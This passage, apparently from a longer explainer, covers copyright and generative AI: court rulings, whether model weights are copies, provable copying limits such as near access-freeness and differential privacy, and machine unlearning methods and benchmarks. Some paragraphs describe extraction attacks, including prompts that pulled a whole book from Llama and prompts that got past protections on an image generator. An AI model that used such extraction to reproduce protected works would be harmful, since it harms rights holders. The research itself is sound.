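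The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit has since ruled the other way about a different kind of product, a legal research tool. Ross Intelligence, a now-defunct start-up, had trained the tool on editorial material from Westlaw, a legal database. In autumn 2026 the court held that this was not fair use, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

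Some plaintiffs want trained models destroyed as well as files deleted. In its complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, the New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets" that incorporate its works. The court has not granted this request, and Judge Stein's ruling on fair use could remove the basis for it.

These remedies do quite different things, and a developer could comply with one without doing any of the others.

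| Remedy | Where it has come up | What it leaves in place by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Delete particular files | *Bartz* settlement | Models already trained, and copies or derivative works from other sources |
| Stop producing certain outputs | *GEMA v. Suno*, a German case about songs | The weights and any stored files |
| Destroy models and training sets | Demand by the New York Times | Copies of the work elsewhere, which the developer might collect again |
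| Retrain without the work | Not ordered or agreed in any of these cases | The old model, unless the developer also deletes it |

An order to destroy a model would pressure a company to retrain, since it would need a replacement to sell. But unless the order also set rules for the new training data, the company could leave the translation and the study guide in.

### Whether the weights are a copy

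Deleting the files is enough only if they are the only copies. If an older model's weights also contain a copy of the novel, the company still has a copy on every server that runs the model, even after deleting the files.

Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which they and several colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. The method used no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same result each time. The prompt contained almost none of the book's text, so the weights must have encoded the rest.

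The U.S. Copyright Act defines a copy as any physical object that holds a work in lasting form, whatever the technology, if someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it, with or without a machine. On this reading, it doesn't matter that nobody can say which weights hold the first chapter. A JPEG file is also a string of numbers, and it loses some of a photograph's detail, but it still counts as at least a partial copy. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly declared in a 2025 report that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case in support.

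The opposing argument starts from the fact that a model can generate far more texts than it could store, so most of them can't have been in the weights beforehand. Suppose a model produces a passage from the novel once in every thousand tries with the same prompt. If the other 999 replies didn't exist until the model generated them, it seems odd to treat the passage differently. Lemley and Cooper compare a model to Microsoft Word, which has everything a person needs to type out *Harry Potter*. Nobody thinks Word contains the book, because the person has to supply the text.

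The comparison with Word fails for the Llama experiment, where a snippet was enough to get the whole book. It works better for a passage that takes thousands of attempts to produce. But even that passage may be far more probable than any other reply, in which case a search for the model's most probable text can find it on the first try, although random sampling would produce it only once in a thousand runs.

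Lemley and Cooper conclude, tentatively, that U.S. courts will probably find a copy only where someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book. It would not contain a copy of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data but which the same procedure failed to reproduce. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.)

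This seems a sensible prediction, but it would be an awkward rule to apply. A model could become an infringing copy just because researchers found a better way to extract text, even if its weights hadn't changed. Testing also takes a lot of computing time. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of graphics processor time to test a single family of models on about 200 books, or about 0.1% of Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated books.

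The rule may also miss copying that is not word for word. When the researchers prompted Llama with the opening of *Sandman Slim*, it produced new text that named the book's hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt. A name alone does not infringe. But Rakoff's KinderGuides ruling treated a character as protected expression, so a model that reliably produced Ishbel Rae and her ledger could hold some of the novelist's expression even if it could not reproduce a page of the book.

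European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model can be a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, against OpenAI. It found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs. The decision was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote in the summer of 2026. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in England held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two courts considered different models and different evidence, so the rulings conflict less directly than they may seem to.

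The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The songs included "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" (n-tv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file and held that memorising the songs in the model was a reproduction (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). It found separate infringements in the training, in offering the model to the public and in the outputs. Suno has to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026) and may no longer produce close imitations of six songs without permission (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*). A filter might be enough to stop the imitations, but it would not remove the copies that the court found in the model.

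U.S. courts have not decided the point. They have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. The judge in *Kadrey* called a version of that claim "nonsensical". Those decisions leave open a narrower claim about a particular book that a model can recite.

If the novelist won such a claim, the old model would on its face infringe her copyright, even if it had never output a word of her book. The developer could still argue that a copy no user can practically extract is too trivial to count, or that it is fair use. If both arguments failed, the developer would have to withdraw the old model or remove the novel from its weights, in addition to deleting the e-book.

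A replacement model trained on perfectly scrubbed data contains no copy of the novel on either view of the law, but the old model remains a problem for as long as anyone keeps it. A company that runs its models only on its own servers can delete the old weights. One that published them, as Meta did with Llama, can't delete the copies others have downloaded.

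## How much protection is left if some derivative works stay in?

A developer that searches billions of documents for *Nine Winters Ashore* will probably miss some of what it should delete. Suppose it finds everything except the film script and the study guide. The new model has then had access to the novel, and the guarantee of a perfect scrub no longer holds. The model might still be very unlikely to reproduce the book, and computer scientists have tried to prove limits on that likelihood. Both main attempts compare the real model with a clean-room model and bound how much more often the real one can copy.

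### Near access-freeness

The older attempt is near access-freeness, or NAF, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, define in terms of "safe" models. For each copyrighted work c, safe_c is a model trained without access to c. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work c, every prompt x and every possible output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(y | x)

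Here k is a number of bits. At k = 0 the two models must behave identically, and each further bit doubles the factor by which p may exceed the safe model. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that are substantially similar to c gives the result that matters for copyright:

p(similar to c | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(similar to c | x)

If the safe model would write something too close to the novel once in 10³⁰ tries, and k is 20, the real model's chance is at most about a million times higher, or one in 10²⁴. But if the safe model has a fair chance of copying, multiplying that chance by 2^k gives a bound too large to be useful.

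Training a separate safe model for every work in a corpus would cost far too much, so Vyas and colleagues make do with two. Their method splits the dataset into halves and trains a model on each, q₁ and q₂. For any prompt, it gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they sum to one:

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Z(x) is the scaling constant. If a work occurs in only one item, one of the two models was not trained on it and can serve as the safe model for that work.

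Suppose each half contains a different poem. Each model outputs its own poem half the time and otherwise outputs the same ordinary text. The combined model outputs neither poem, because the model that wasn't trained on a poem gives it a probability of zero. Only the ordinary text is left, and scaling makes each piece of it twice as likely as it was under q₁ or q₂, so k is 1. In general, k is at most −log₂(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs. This distance is 0 for identical models and 1 for models with no outputs in common.

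Now suppose the novel is in one half and the film script is in the other. Suppose also that both models, given the start of a scene, continue with Ishbel's dialogue half the time. The lower of the two probabilities is one half, so the combined model also produces the dialogue half the time. The two models' probabilities are identical, so TV is 0 and the formula gives k = 0, the best possible score. The formula still correctly measures the distance to q₁ and q₂, but neither is a safe model for the novel any more.

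Vyas and colleagues were aware of this. Their basic method assumes that each copyrighted work appears in at most one item, and they suggest grouping items by content or author to keep related ones together. They tested a variant, CP-k, on a dataset of small photographs, with copies of two pictures added until they made up about 2% of the data. A model trained on everything reproduced both pictures. CP-k draws outputs from that model and rejects any to which q₁ or q₂ assigns a much lower probability than the model does. It rejected only 3.5% of outputs, and neither picture appeared in 2,000 samples. But the split had put all the copies of each picture in the same half, as Barak explains in the blog post about the work. This was easy because the researchers had added the copies themselves, but it would be hard in a dataset where the copies still had to be found.

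If a work might appear in as many as m items, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts instead. At least one part is then free of the work, and the combined model is likely to produce only what all m + 1 models are likely to produce. The developer needs an upper limit on the number of items that contain the work, but doesn't need to know which ones they are. For *Nine Winters Ashore*, with seven undisputed items in the corpus, eight parts would be enough, and each model would learn from an eighth of the data. For a popular work on the web, the number of parts would be impractically large. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) cites research that found some examples more than 60,000 times in datasets whose makers said they had removed duplicates.

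A newer method avoids splitting the data by using one safe model for all works. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, trained a small model, TinyComma 1.8B, on public-domain and openly licensed text only. As a larger model such as Llama 3.1 70B writes, their software limits how far its choice of each token can depart from TinyComma's. The whole reply has a fixed budget for such departures. Tokens on which the models agree leave more of it for later, and a prompt that the larger model seems to have memorised uses some up in advance. (The budget limits an average form of divergence, which is a weaker condition than the one above.)

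Across six pairs of models, the method reduced the gap in measured copying between the unprotected model and the safe one by up to 75%, with little loss of fluency. The tests used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and counted matching words, so they would not detect a borrowed character or plot. The formal guarantee also depends on what the openly licensed text contains. If TinyComma's training data include a freely licensed review that quotes three paragraphs of the novel, TinyComma is not a safe model for those paragraphs.

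### How NAF fails even without leftovers

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy NAF and still give a user the training data word for word, even if no work appears twice. One proof uses a prompt that contains only ideas, which nobody owns. Suppose that the training method also builds an index from the ideas in each work to its full text, and that a user asks for "a selkie story set in a herring cannery". The model trained on the half with the novel always returns the novel. The other model's index has no entry for these ideas, so it generates a new story, and the probability that this matches the novel exactly is tiny, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Every other text has a probability of zero under the first model, so only the novel is possible under both, and scaling raises its probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1.

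This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their method lets k vary with the prompt. For this prompt k is about 332 bits, so the bound on the probability of copying is 2³³² times 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1. The bound holds even if the model copies every time.

Fixing k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a user can ask more than once. Cohen imagines a safe model that answers every prompt with random coin flips, and a real model that answers prompt 1 with the first ten bits of its training data, prompt 2 with the ten bits starting at the second bit, and so on. Coin flips would match any given ten bits once in 1,024 tries, so the real model satisfies NAF with k = 10. A novel of half a million characters takes about four million bits, which a user could collect with 400,000 prompts. A smaller k only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the model can favour the correct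 bit about 54% of the time, and a user can recover that bit by repeating the prompt several thousand times and taking the majority answer.

Cohen calls a training method tainted if a user who knows only the ideas of some work in the training data can follow a fixed procedure that produces a copy of something in the data more than 99% of the time. The same procedure has to work for every possible dataset, so it can't already contain the texts, and the copying can't be the user's fault. Cohen argues that a definition should rule out tainted training to count as copyright protection, and NAF doesn't.

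Both proofs use models that someone would have to design to leak, but there is some evidence that more ordinary models can leak too. Cohen describes an attack by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a version of CP-k. Prompting it with a picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%. Specially written prompts raised the two rates to 8.52% and 77.36%. The version they attacked kept a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original theorem doesn't quite cover it.

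Saha and colleagues also tested CP-k on language and image models they had fine-tuned. Stricter settings hardly reduced an attacker's success at reconstructing training items or at detecting which items had been in the data. The detection result is less damaging because NAF limits only what a model outputs, and Vyas and colleagues accept that the weights might hold the entire training set. The reconstruction result is more of a problem, since reconstructing an item means getting its content out of the model.

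### A guarantee for careful users

Cohen's own guarantee covers the user's finished work, however many prompts it took. It protects β-blameless users, whose chance of copying with the clean-room model is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if, for every β-blameless user of the real model, the probability of producing something substantially similar to any copyrighted work is at most κ. No tainted method meets this definition, under the mild assumption that the same ideas can be expressed in many dissimilar ways.

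To achieve it, Cohen uses differential privacy, a property of training methods that researchers first developed to protect personal data. In practice, a developer limits how much each item can change the weights and adds random noise. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[Train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D′) ∈ S] + δ

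A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit. The inequality also holds for anything people later do with the model, such as prompting it and editing its replies.

This limits the influence of one item, but scrubbing a novel can remove many. Cohen therefore requires the dataset to be golden, meaning that at most one item in it stems from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset can contain the novel itself if no other item in it stems from the novel. In the twelve-item corpus, the developer could keep the pirated copy and delete the translation, the script and everything else that stems from the novel. If it kept the script instead, it would also have to delete the film review, which quotes the scriptwriter's own lines.

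(Vyas and colleagues had used "golden dataset" for one whose contents are all either licensed or free of copyright. A dataset holding both the licensed translation and the licensed script could be golden in their sense but not in Cohen's.)

Cohen's theorem is that if training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and the dataset is golden and gives access to N copyrighted works, then training is (κ, β)-clean for any

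κ ≥ (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

The proof is short:

1. A user who copies must copy either a work to which the dataset gives no access or one of the N works to which it does. The total chance of copying is at most the sum of the chances for these cases.
2. For works to which the dataset gives no access, scrubbing removes nothing, so the real model is already the clean-room model. A β-blameless user copies any of these works with probability at most β.
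3. For each of the N other works, scrubbing removes exactly one item, because the dataset is golden. By differential privacy, the chance of copying that work with the real model is at most e^ε times the chance in the clean room, plus δ.
4. The user is β-blameless, so the clean-room chance is at most β. The real chance is therefore at most e^ε β + δ for each work.
5. Adding up N of these terms and the β from step 2 gives (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ.

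Cohen illustrates the result with ε = 5, N = 200,000 and two users. Stephen King, writing a bestseller, might accept a one-in-a-billion risk of copying (κ = 10⁻⁹), while someone writing a wedding toast might accept one in ten (κ = 0.1). With δ = 0, the arithmetic is:

- e⁵ ≈ 148.4, so e⁵ × 200,000 + 1 ≈ 29.7 million
- for King, β = 10⁻⁹ / 29.7 million ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷
- for the toast, β = 0.1 / 29.7 million ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

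Cohen's paper gives about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶. These figures seem to leave out the factor e^ε, since κ/N alone is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The difference matters most for the toast. By the printed figure, any user with β between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, the range Cohen thinks achievable, can write the toast at a one-in-ten risk. By the formula, only users with β near 10⁻⁹ can, and a user with β = 10⁻⁶ gets no guarantee, because κ is about 30 and a probability can't exceed 1. The values of δ used in practice are also a problem. Saha and colleagues trained their private models with δ = 10⁻⁵, which would make Nδ alone equal to 2 for 200,000 works.

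Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical for this reason, but also thinks the factor N is far too pessimistic. A realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat, so a user who wants a bird runs no risk of copying that character. If only 50 works in the dataset had ideas anything like the toast's, and the proof could ignore the others, a user with β = 10⁻⁶ would have a κ of about 0.7%. Nobody has yet proved a version of the theorem that allows this.

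### What each leftover item costs

The same reasoning shows what happens when a dataset isn't golden. Suppose that m items stemming from the novel remain, and that δ = 0, which is known as pure differential privacy. Deleting them one at a time leads from the actual dataset to the scrubbed one in m steps. Each step can change the probability of copying by a factor of e^ε, so together they can change it by e^(mε). For a user with β = 10⁻⁹ and a model trained with ε = 5, the limits for this one novel are:

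| Items left in (m) | Factor e^(5m) | Greatest chance of copying the novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 1 in 7 million |
| 2 | 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 1 in 300 |
| 4 | 485 million | About 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 72 billion | No guarantee |
| 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | No guarantee |

So a developer that missed only the script and the study guide could still promise this user some protection if it had trained the model privately. With ordinary training there is no factor to calculate, and even one leftover item can leave the user with no proven protection.

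The developer could compensate for derivative works left in the data by using a smaller ε. It would need ε = 0.5 to allow for ten items and keep the total factor at e⁵, which normally means more noise and a worse model. For a text with 60,000 copies, ε would have to be less than 0.0001, and a model trained that way would learn almost nothing from any document. Saha and colleagues avoid the need for a golden dataset by stating their own guarantee for groups of items that share a work's expression, but someone still has to know how large the groups can get.

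Leftover derivatives reduce protection for the work they came from, but not for other works. Ten stray copies of *Nine Winters Ashore* undermine any guarantee that the model won't copy anything, because the sum in the proof includes the novel. They don't change the limit for another book that has only one item in the data.

These numbers are also upper limits, and actual copying may be much rarer. Saha and colleagues trained some of their models with ε = 50, which gives a factor of e⁵⁰ for a single item, the same 5 × 10²¹ as in the last row of the table. Attackers still did worse against those models than against ones protected by CP-k. Private training probably helps even when ε is far too large for the proof to guarantee much, but a developer can't use that to tell the novelist how safe her book is.

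### Is this the right thing to measure?

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object that both methods also limit lawful influence, such as borrowed facts and parody. For example, the Supreme Court allowed the rap group 2 Live Crew to take lyrics and music from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody. Differential privacy hides whatever is particular to one item, whether or not anyone owns it. If only one document in the corpus mentions that herring canneries once hired bookkeepers by the season, a privately trained model may not learn this, though anyone can repeat that fact.

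NAF is more flexible in principle, since a developer can choose the safe models. The developer could train the safe model for Orbison's song on the song itself, so that the model learns to write parodies of it. But Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this achieves little unless the safe models for all other works are trained on the song too. The final model has to stay close to every safe model, so it is unlikely to produce the parody if even one of them assigns it a low probability.

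They are also concerned about leftover derivatives, and give the example of the 16 portraits of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol made from one photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright without having access to the photograph. By the formula above, 16 such items at ε = 5 give a factor of e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴.

Cohen agrees with both criticisms but denies that anyone was proposing to replace copyright law with a formula. The golden-data requirement addresses the second criticism, at least in theory. The first remains a drawback, though probably an acceptable one for a company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits. The formula would still be a poor basis for deciding what a model may lawfully produce.

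Cohen also concedes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal objection that copying from another source is no defence, and calls access a "red herring" here. Any protection NAF gives comes from making similar outputs rare.

*Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) explains why a low rate of copying doesn't help much in court. Before a model writes anything, a low rate is a good reason to expect no infringement. But once the novelist has a particular story from the model, the judge can compare it with her book directly, and how rarely the model writes such stories makes no difference.

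Chiba-Okabe also finds that NAF could hurt her case. A close resemblance is normally good evidence that a defendant had access to a work, but it is weaker evidence against a NAF model, which is almost as likely to produce the resemblance without access. Suppose a court starts with a 10% belief that the novel was in the training data. If it accepts that the model satisfies NAF with k = 1, even a very close match should raise that belief to no more than about 18%. Chiba-Okabe calls this effect ethically questionable because it would benefit a developer that keeps its training data secret.

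The practical objection is that the golden dataset is hard to make. Cohen calls the task "hopeless" at the scale needed to train a large model from scratch. Even a fine-tuning set of the size Cohen considers feasible would take a lot of work, since 20,000 items make almost 200 million pairs to compare. Software would have to pick out the pairs likely to be related for an expert to judge, and it could easily miss a pair such as the Spanish translation and an English study guide.

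### Who pays when copying happens anyway

Cohen also proposes a rule for who should pay when a user's work infringes. The company that provides the model would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and otherwise the user would. Experts for each side would examine the data and testify. If they found both the pirated copy of *Nine Winters Ashore* and the study guide, the company would pay the novelist. If they found only the pirated copy, the user would pay, because the theorem covers a work that appears once and a careful user should have been safe.

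Unlike OpenAI's terms, the rule would put no conditions on how people use the model, and nobody would have to reconstruct a user's prompts and edits. It would also give companies a reason to clean their data, because each duplicate they removed would reduce what they might owe. They could pass some of the cost on to suppliers who had promised them golden data. Cohen acknowledges that the rule makes sense only for models trained with differential privacy on data that are meant to be golden.

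Cohen describes how often a work appears as a clear question of fact. That is true for exact copies, but the experts would also have to decide whether the plot summary and the fan fiction count, and those are legal disputes. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* notes that a plaintiff who wants to prove copying into a dataset needs to find only one item, while a defendant has to show that there are none. Under Cohen's rule, a user who wanted the company to pay would need to find at least two, in the company's own dataset. If the experts failed to recognise a derivative, the user would have to pay instead.

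## How does removing data differ from unlearning in a trained model?

A company whose chatbot can already reproduce *Nine Winters Ashore* may prefer to alter the existing model through unlearning rather than scrub the data and train a new one.

### What unlearning has to match

The developer starts with a dataset D and a forget set F, the list of training items whose influence it wants to remove. D \ F is the dataset with those items deleted. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure whose results have the same probability distribution as the results of retraining on D \ F:

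Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≡ Train(D \ F)

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so there is no single retrained model to match.

Approximate unlearning allows a gap of up to τ:

Dist(Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(D \ F)) ≤ τ

Dist can measure the distance between the models' weights or between their answers to a set of prompts. One common choice reuses the inequality from differential privacy. For every set S of possible results, it requires

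Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D \ F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. A model trained with differential privacy already meets this condition for any single item, before anyone has asked for a removal.

None of these formulas determines F, but scrubbing does. For the novel, the full forget set contains every item with an arrow from c:

F_c = (w ∈ D : (c, w) ∈ E), so D \ F_c = scrub(D, c)

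A developer that applies an exact method to everything on this list gets the clean-room model. If it removes only the pirated copy, it gets the equivalent of a model retrained on the other eleven items, including the translation, the film script and the study guide. Even though the method worked perfectly, the model has still had access to the novel through those items. Comparing it with a retrained model won't reveal the problem, because the retrained model learned from the same items.

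Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They think a correctly unlearned model should be able to use whatever information remains in authorised data, even if an outsider concludes that the unlearning failed. The novelist might answer that she authorised the translation for people to read, not for training.

In another respect, exact unlearning requires more than copyright does. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trained a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. The model has to stop reproducing those solutions and also lose any general improvement in mathematics it gained from them, unless a model retrained without them would have it too. Like differential privacy, exact unlearning can therefore remove facts that nobody owns.

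### Retraining one part of a model

Exact unlearning is easy when a model is simple enough. Suppose a model is the average of a list of numbers, stored as a total and a count. To remove one number, the developer subtracts it from the total and lowers the count by one. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), the first unlearning method, by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, applied this idea to algorithms that depend on their data only through a small number of sums. Language models don't work this way, because each training step depends on the weights produced by all the earlier steps.

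Bourtoule and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, instead limited how much of a model any one item could affect. They called their method SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated":

1. The developer splits the dataset into shards, with each item in exactly one shard, and divides each shard into slices.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving the weights before each addition. The models never exchange updates.
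3. To answer a query, it runs all the models and combines their answers.
4. To remove an item, it deletes the item from its shard, goes back to the weights saved before that slice was added, and retrains that one model from there.

The result is exact, because the other models were never trained on the item. With ten shards of equal size, removing the pirated copy requires repeating at most a tenth of the original training. But seven of the corpus's twelve items undisputedly stem from the novel. If the developer assigned items to shards at random, removing all seven would on average mean retraining about five of the ten models. Removing a text with thousands of copies would mean retraining all ten. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists requests that affect several shards at once among the method's main limitations.

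The developer could avoid this by putting everything related to the novel in one shard. To do so, it would have to find the derivative works before training, and it could then leave them out instead.

Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each removal, but each model learns from less data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* reports that SISA preserves accuracy on simple tasks, while complex tasks need techniques such as transfer learning, in which each model starts from weights already trained on other data. If that other data included the novel, retraining a shard's model doesn't remove the novel's influence.

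Combining the models' answers is also difficult. SISA was built for classification, where ten models can vote on whether a picture shows a cat. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) found that voting didn't suit most of the tasks it studied and devised replacements. To generate artificial data, it pooled samples from all the models. A chatbot could average the models' next-token probabilities, but the company would have to run all ten for every reply.

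A developer also cannot apply SISA to a model that has already been trained without it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model that was not trained in shards and so has no separate part to retrain.

### Making a passage less likely

For an existing language model, developers usually try further fine-tuning instead. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. For a passage y that follows a prompt x, the model's loss is −log p(y | x), which is small when the model considers the passage likely. Training changes the weights θ to lower the loss. Gradient ascent raises it for the passages in F:

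L_F(θ) = average over F of −log p_θ(y | x)

θ′ = θ + η ∇L_F(θ)

Here ∇L_F is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The developer feeds in paragraphs of the novel, computes the gradient, adjusts the weights and repeats. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point, and running it too long makes the model worse at writing anything. Developers often add a second term that rewards good predictions on text they want to keep.

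Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a gentler version. In ordinary preference training, a developer shows a model pairs of replies and trains it to favour the better one. NPO keeps only the bad replies, here the passages in F. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, give its loss in a form that simplifies to

ℓ_F(θ) = average over F of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = p_θ(y | x) / p_θ₀(y | x)

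The ratio r compares the passage's current probability with its probability under the original weights, θ₀. It starts at 1, and the loss falls towards zero as r does. NPO initially pushes the passage's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as the passage becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the push has dropped to about 2% of its initial strength by the time r reaches 10⁻²⁰. For a 100-token passage, an r of 10⁻²⁰ means each token is only about 1.6 times less likely on average than it was originally.

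Gradient ascent and NPO take far less compute than retraining, but neither comes with a proof that the result is close to Train(D \ F). Neither formula includes the retrained model. Suppose one chapter of the novel quotes the nineteenth-century folk tale. A retrained model would still learn those lines from the folk tale itself, which stays in the data. Gradient ascent and NPO would make the quoted lines less likely along with the rest of the chapter.

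Some methods do come with such a proof. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of them are for models that choose from a fixed set of labels, and they don't carry over easily to models that generate text.

### Removal and suppression

Yoon and colleagues therefore classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression rather than unlearning. They also exclude several other popular techniques, such as training a model to answer "I don't know", overwriting a fact with a false one, and filtering replies. They don't object to any of these, but they want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining on D \ F. Most of what researchers call unlearning in language models doesn't meet that standard.

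Suppression probably won't satisfy a legal duty to delete training data, but Bogen and colleagues note that it is sometimes all the law requires. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. Google had to hide the results from users in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, even when nothing like the Mickey Mouse photographs is left behind. A model trained without any document that contains a certain phone number may still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A developer who widens F to prevent this has to decide where to stop. To keep an image generator from drawing Spiderman, the developer could delete the official pictures but leave in photographs of Halloween costumes, or delete everything to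 do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue. "Retraining without Spiderman" would produce a different model in each case, so it can't serve as a standard until someone has chosen F.

In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) show that a model can retain facts that unlearning appears to have removed. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on facts about invented authors, and tried to remove some of those facts with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to chosen texts. When they asked about an author by name, the share of answers that leaked a fact fell from 98.25% to 4%. For indirect questions, such as what the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" did for a living, the share fell only from 15.6% to 14.55%, so RMU had mostly taught the model not to respond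 to certain names.

Unlearning can fail even when the forget set is complete. Yoon and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted harmful examples in the training data, then applied unlearning methods using the exact list of those examples. The methods often failed to undo the resulting behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues agree that stopping a model from answering is often enough if the only aim is to control what users see. A novelist who just wants the chatbot to stop reciting her book could reasonably settle for this kind of suppression. She would have less reason to settle if a court treated the weights themselves as a copy, as the Munich court did with song lyrics. Suppressed material can also return after a little fine-tuning, or after quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. If American courts decide whether a model contains a copy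 by how easily someone can extract the work, a company could cause its model to legally contain a copy again just by quantising it.

### What TOFU and MUSE compare

Researchers usually test unlearning on benchmarks, and the best known are TOFU and MUSE. TOFU ("Task of Fictitious Unlearning") consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some of them, often 20. For reference, they also fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on only the remaining authors. This reference model takes little compute to make because they repeat only the fine-tuning.

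TOFU's main score uses the ratio between the probabilities a model gives to correct and wrong answers. A statistical test checks whether these ratios follow the same distribution in the unlearned model and the reference model. This test is close to the formal definition of unlearning, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU without the reference model and only measure how rarely the unlearned model gives the correct answer.

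MUSE includes a test on the *Harry Potter* books and a reference model retrained without them. It measures whether a model can continue passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data. MUSE scores only the third directly against the reference model. For the other two, it counts lower scores as better, although a model that never saw the books might not score zero.

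Kim, Kim and colleagues found that the TOFU reference model leaked facts in 23.75% of its answers to direct questions about authors absent from its training data. NPO leaked facts in 8.5% of its answers, and gradient ascent with a term for retained text in 0%, but both achieved these lower rates by writing replies that the reference model would hardly ever produce. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how probable a reply is under the reference model, that model's own replies averaged 0.86, NPO's 0.05 and gradient ascent's less than 0.01.

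Part of the 23.75% is probably guesswork. When asked how Baku had inspired one of the authors, the reference mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture. The judge, another language model, counted this as a leak, although almost anyone could have guessed it. Other answers are harder to explain as guesses. For example, the reference correctly said that a romance writer had occasionally tried historical fiction. A language model wrote the TOFU profiles, so they may be similar enough for the reference to infer some facts from the authors it did see.

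Kim, Kim and colleagues conclude that matching a model retrained without the data is the wrong goal for protecting someone's secrets. It seems the better goal for copyright, because the developer has no reason to suppress independent creation.

Both benchmarks supply the complete forget set in advance. TOFU's biographies of invented authors have no translations or study guides, so a good score on TOFU is no evidence that a method can handle derivative works.

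### When the forget set is wrong

Some experiments deliberately use a faulty forget set. Wang and colleagues kept every item but damaged the texts, then tried to suppress a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of hazardous biology. The model initially scored 64% on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. RMU reduced this to 32% with the original texts and 31% with paraphrases written by a language model. Hiding up to about 30% of the words in each text also made little difference, but RMU worked less well when more words were hidden.

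They also applied NPO to a model that had memorised the *Harry Potter* books:
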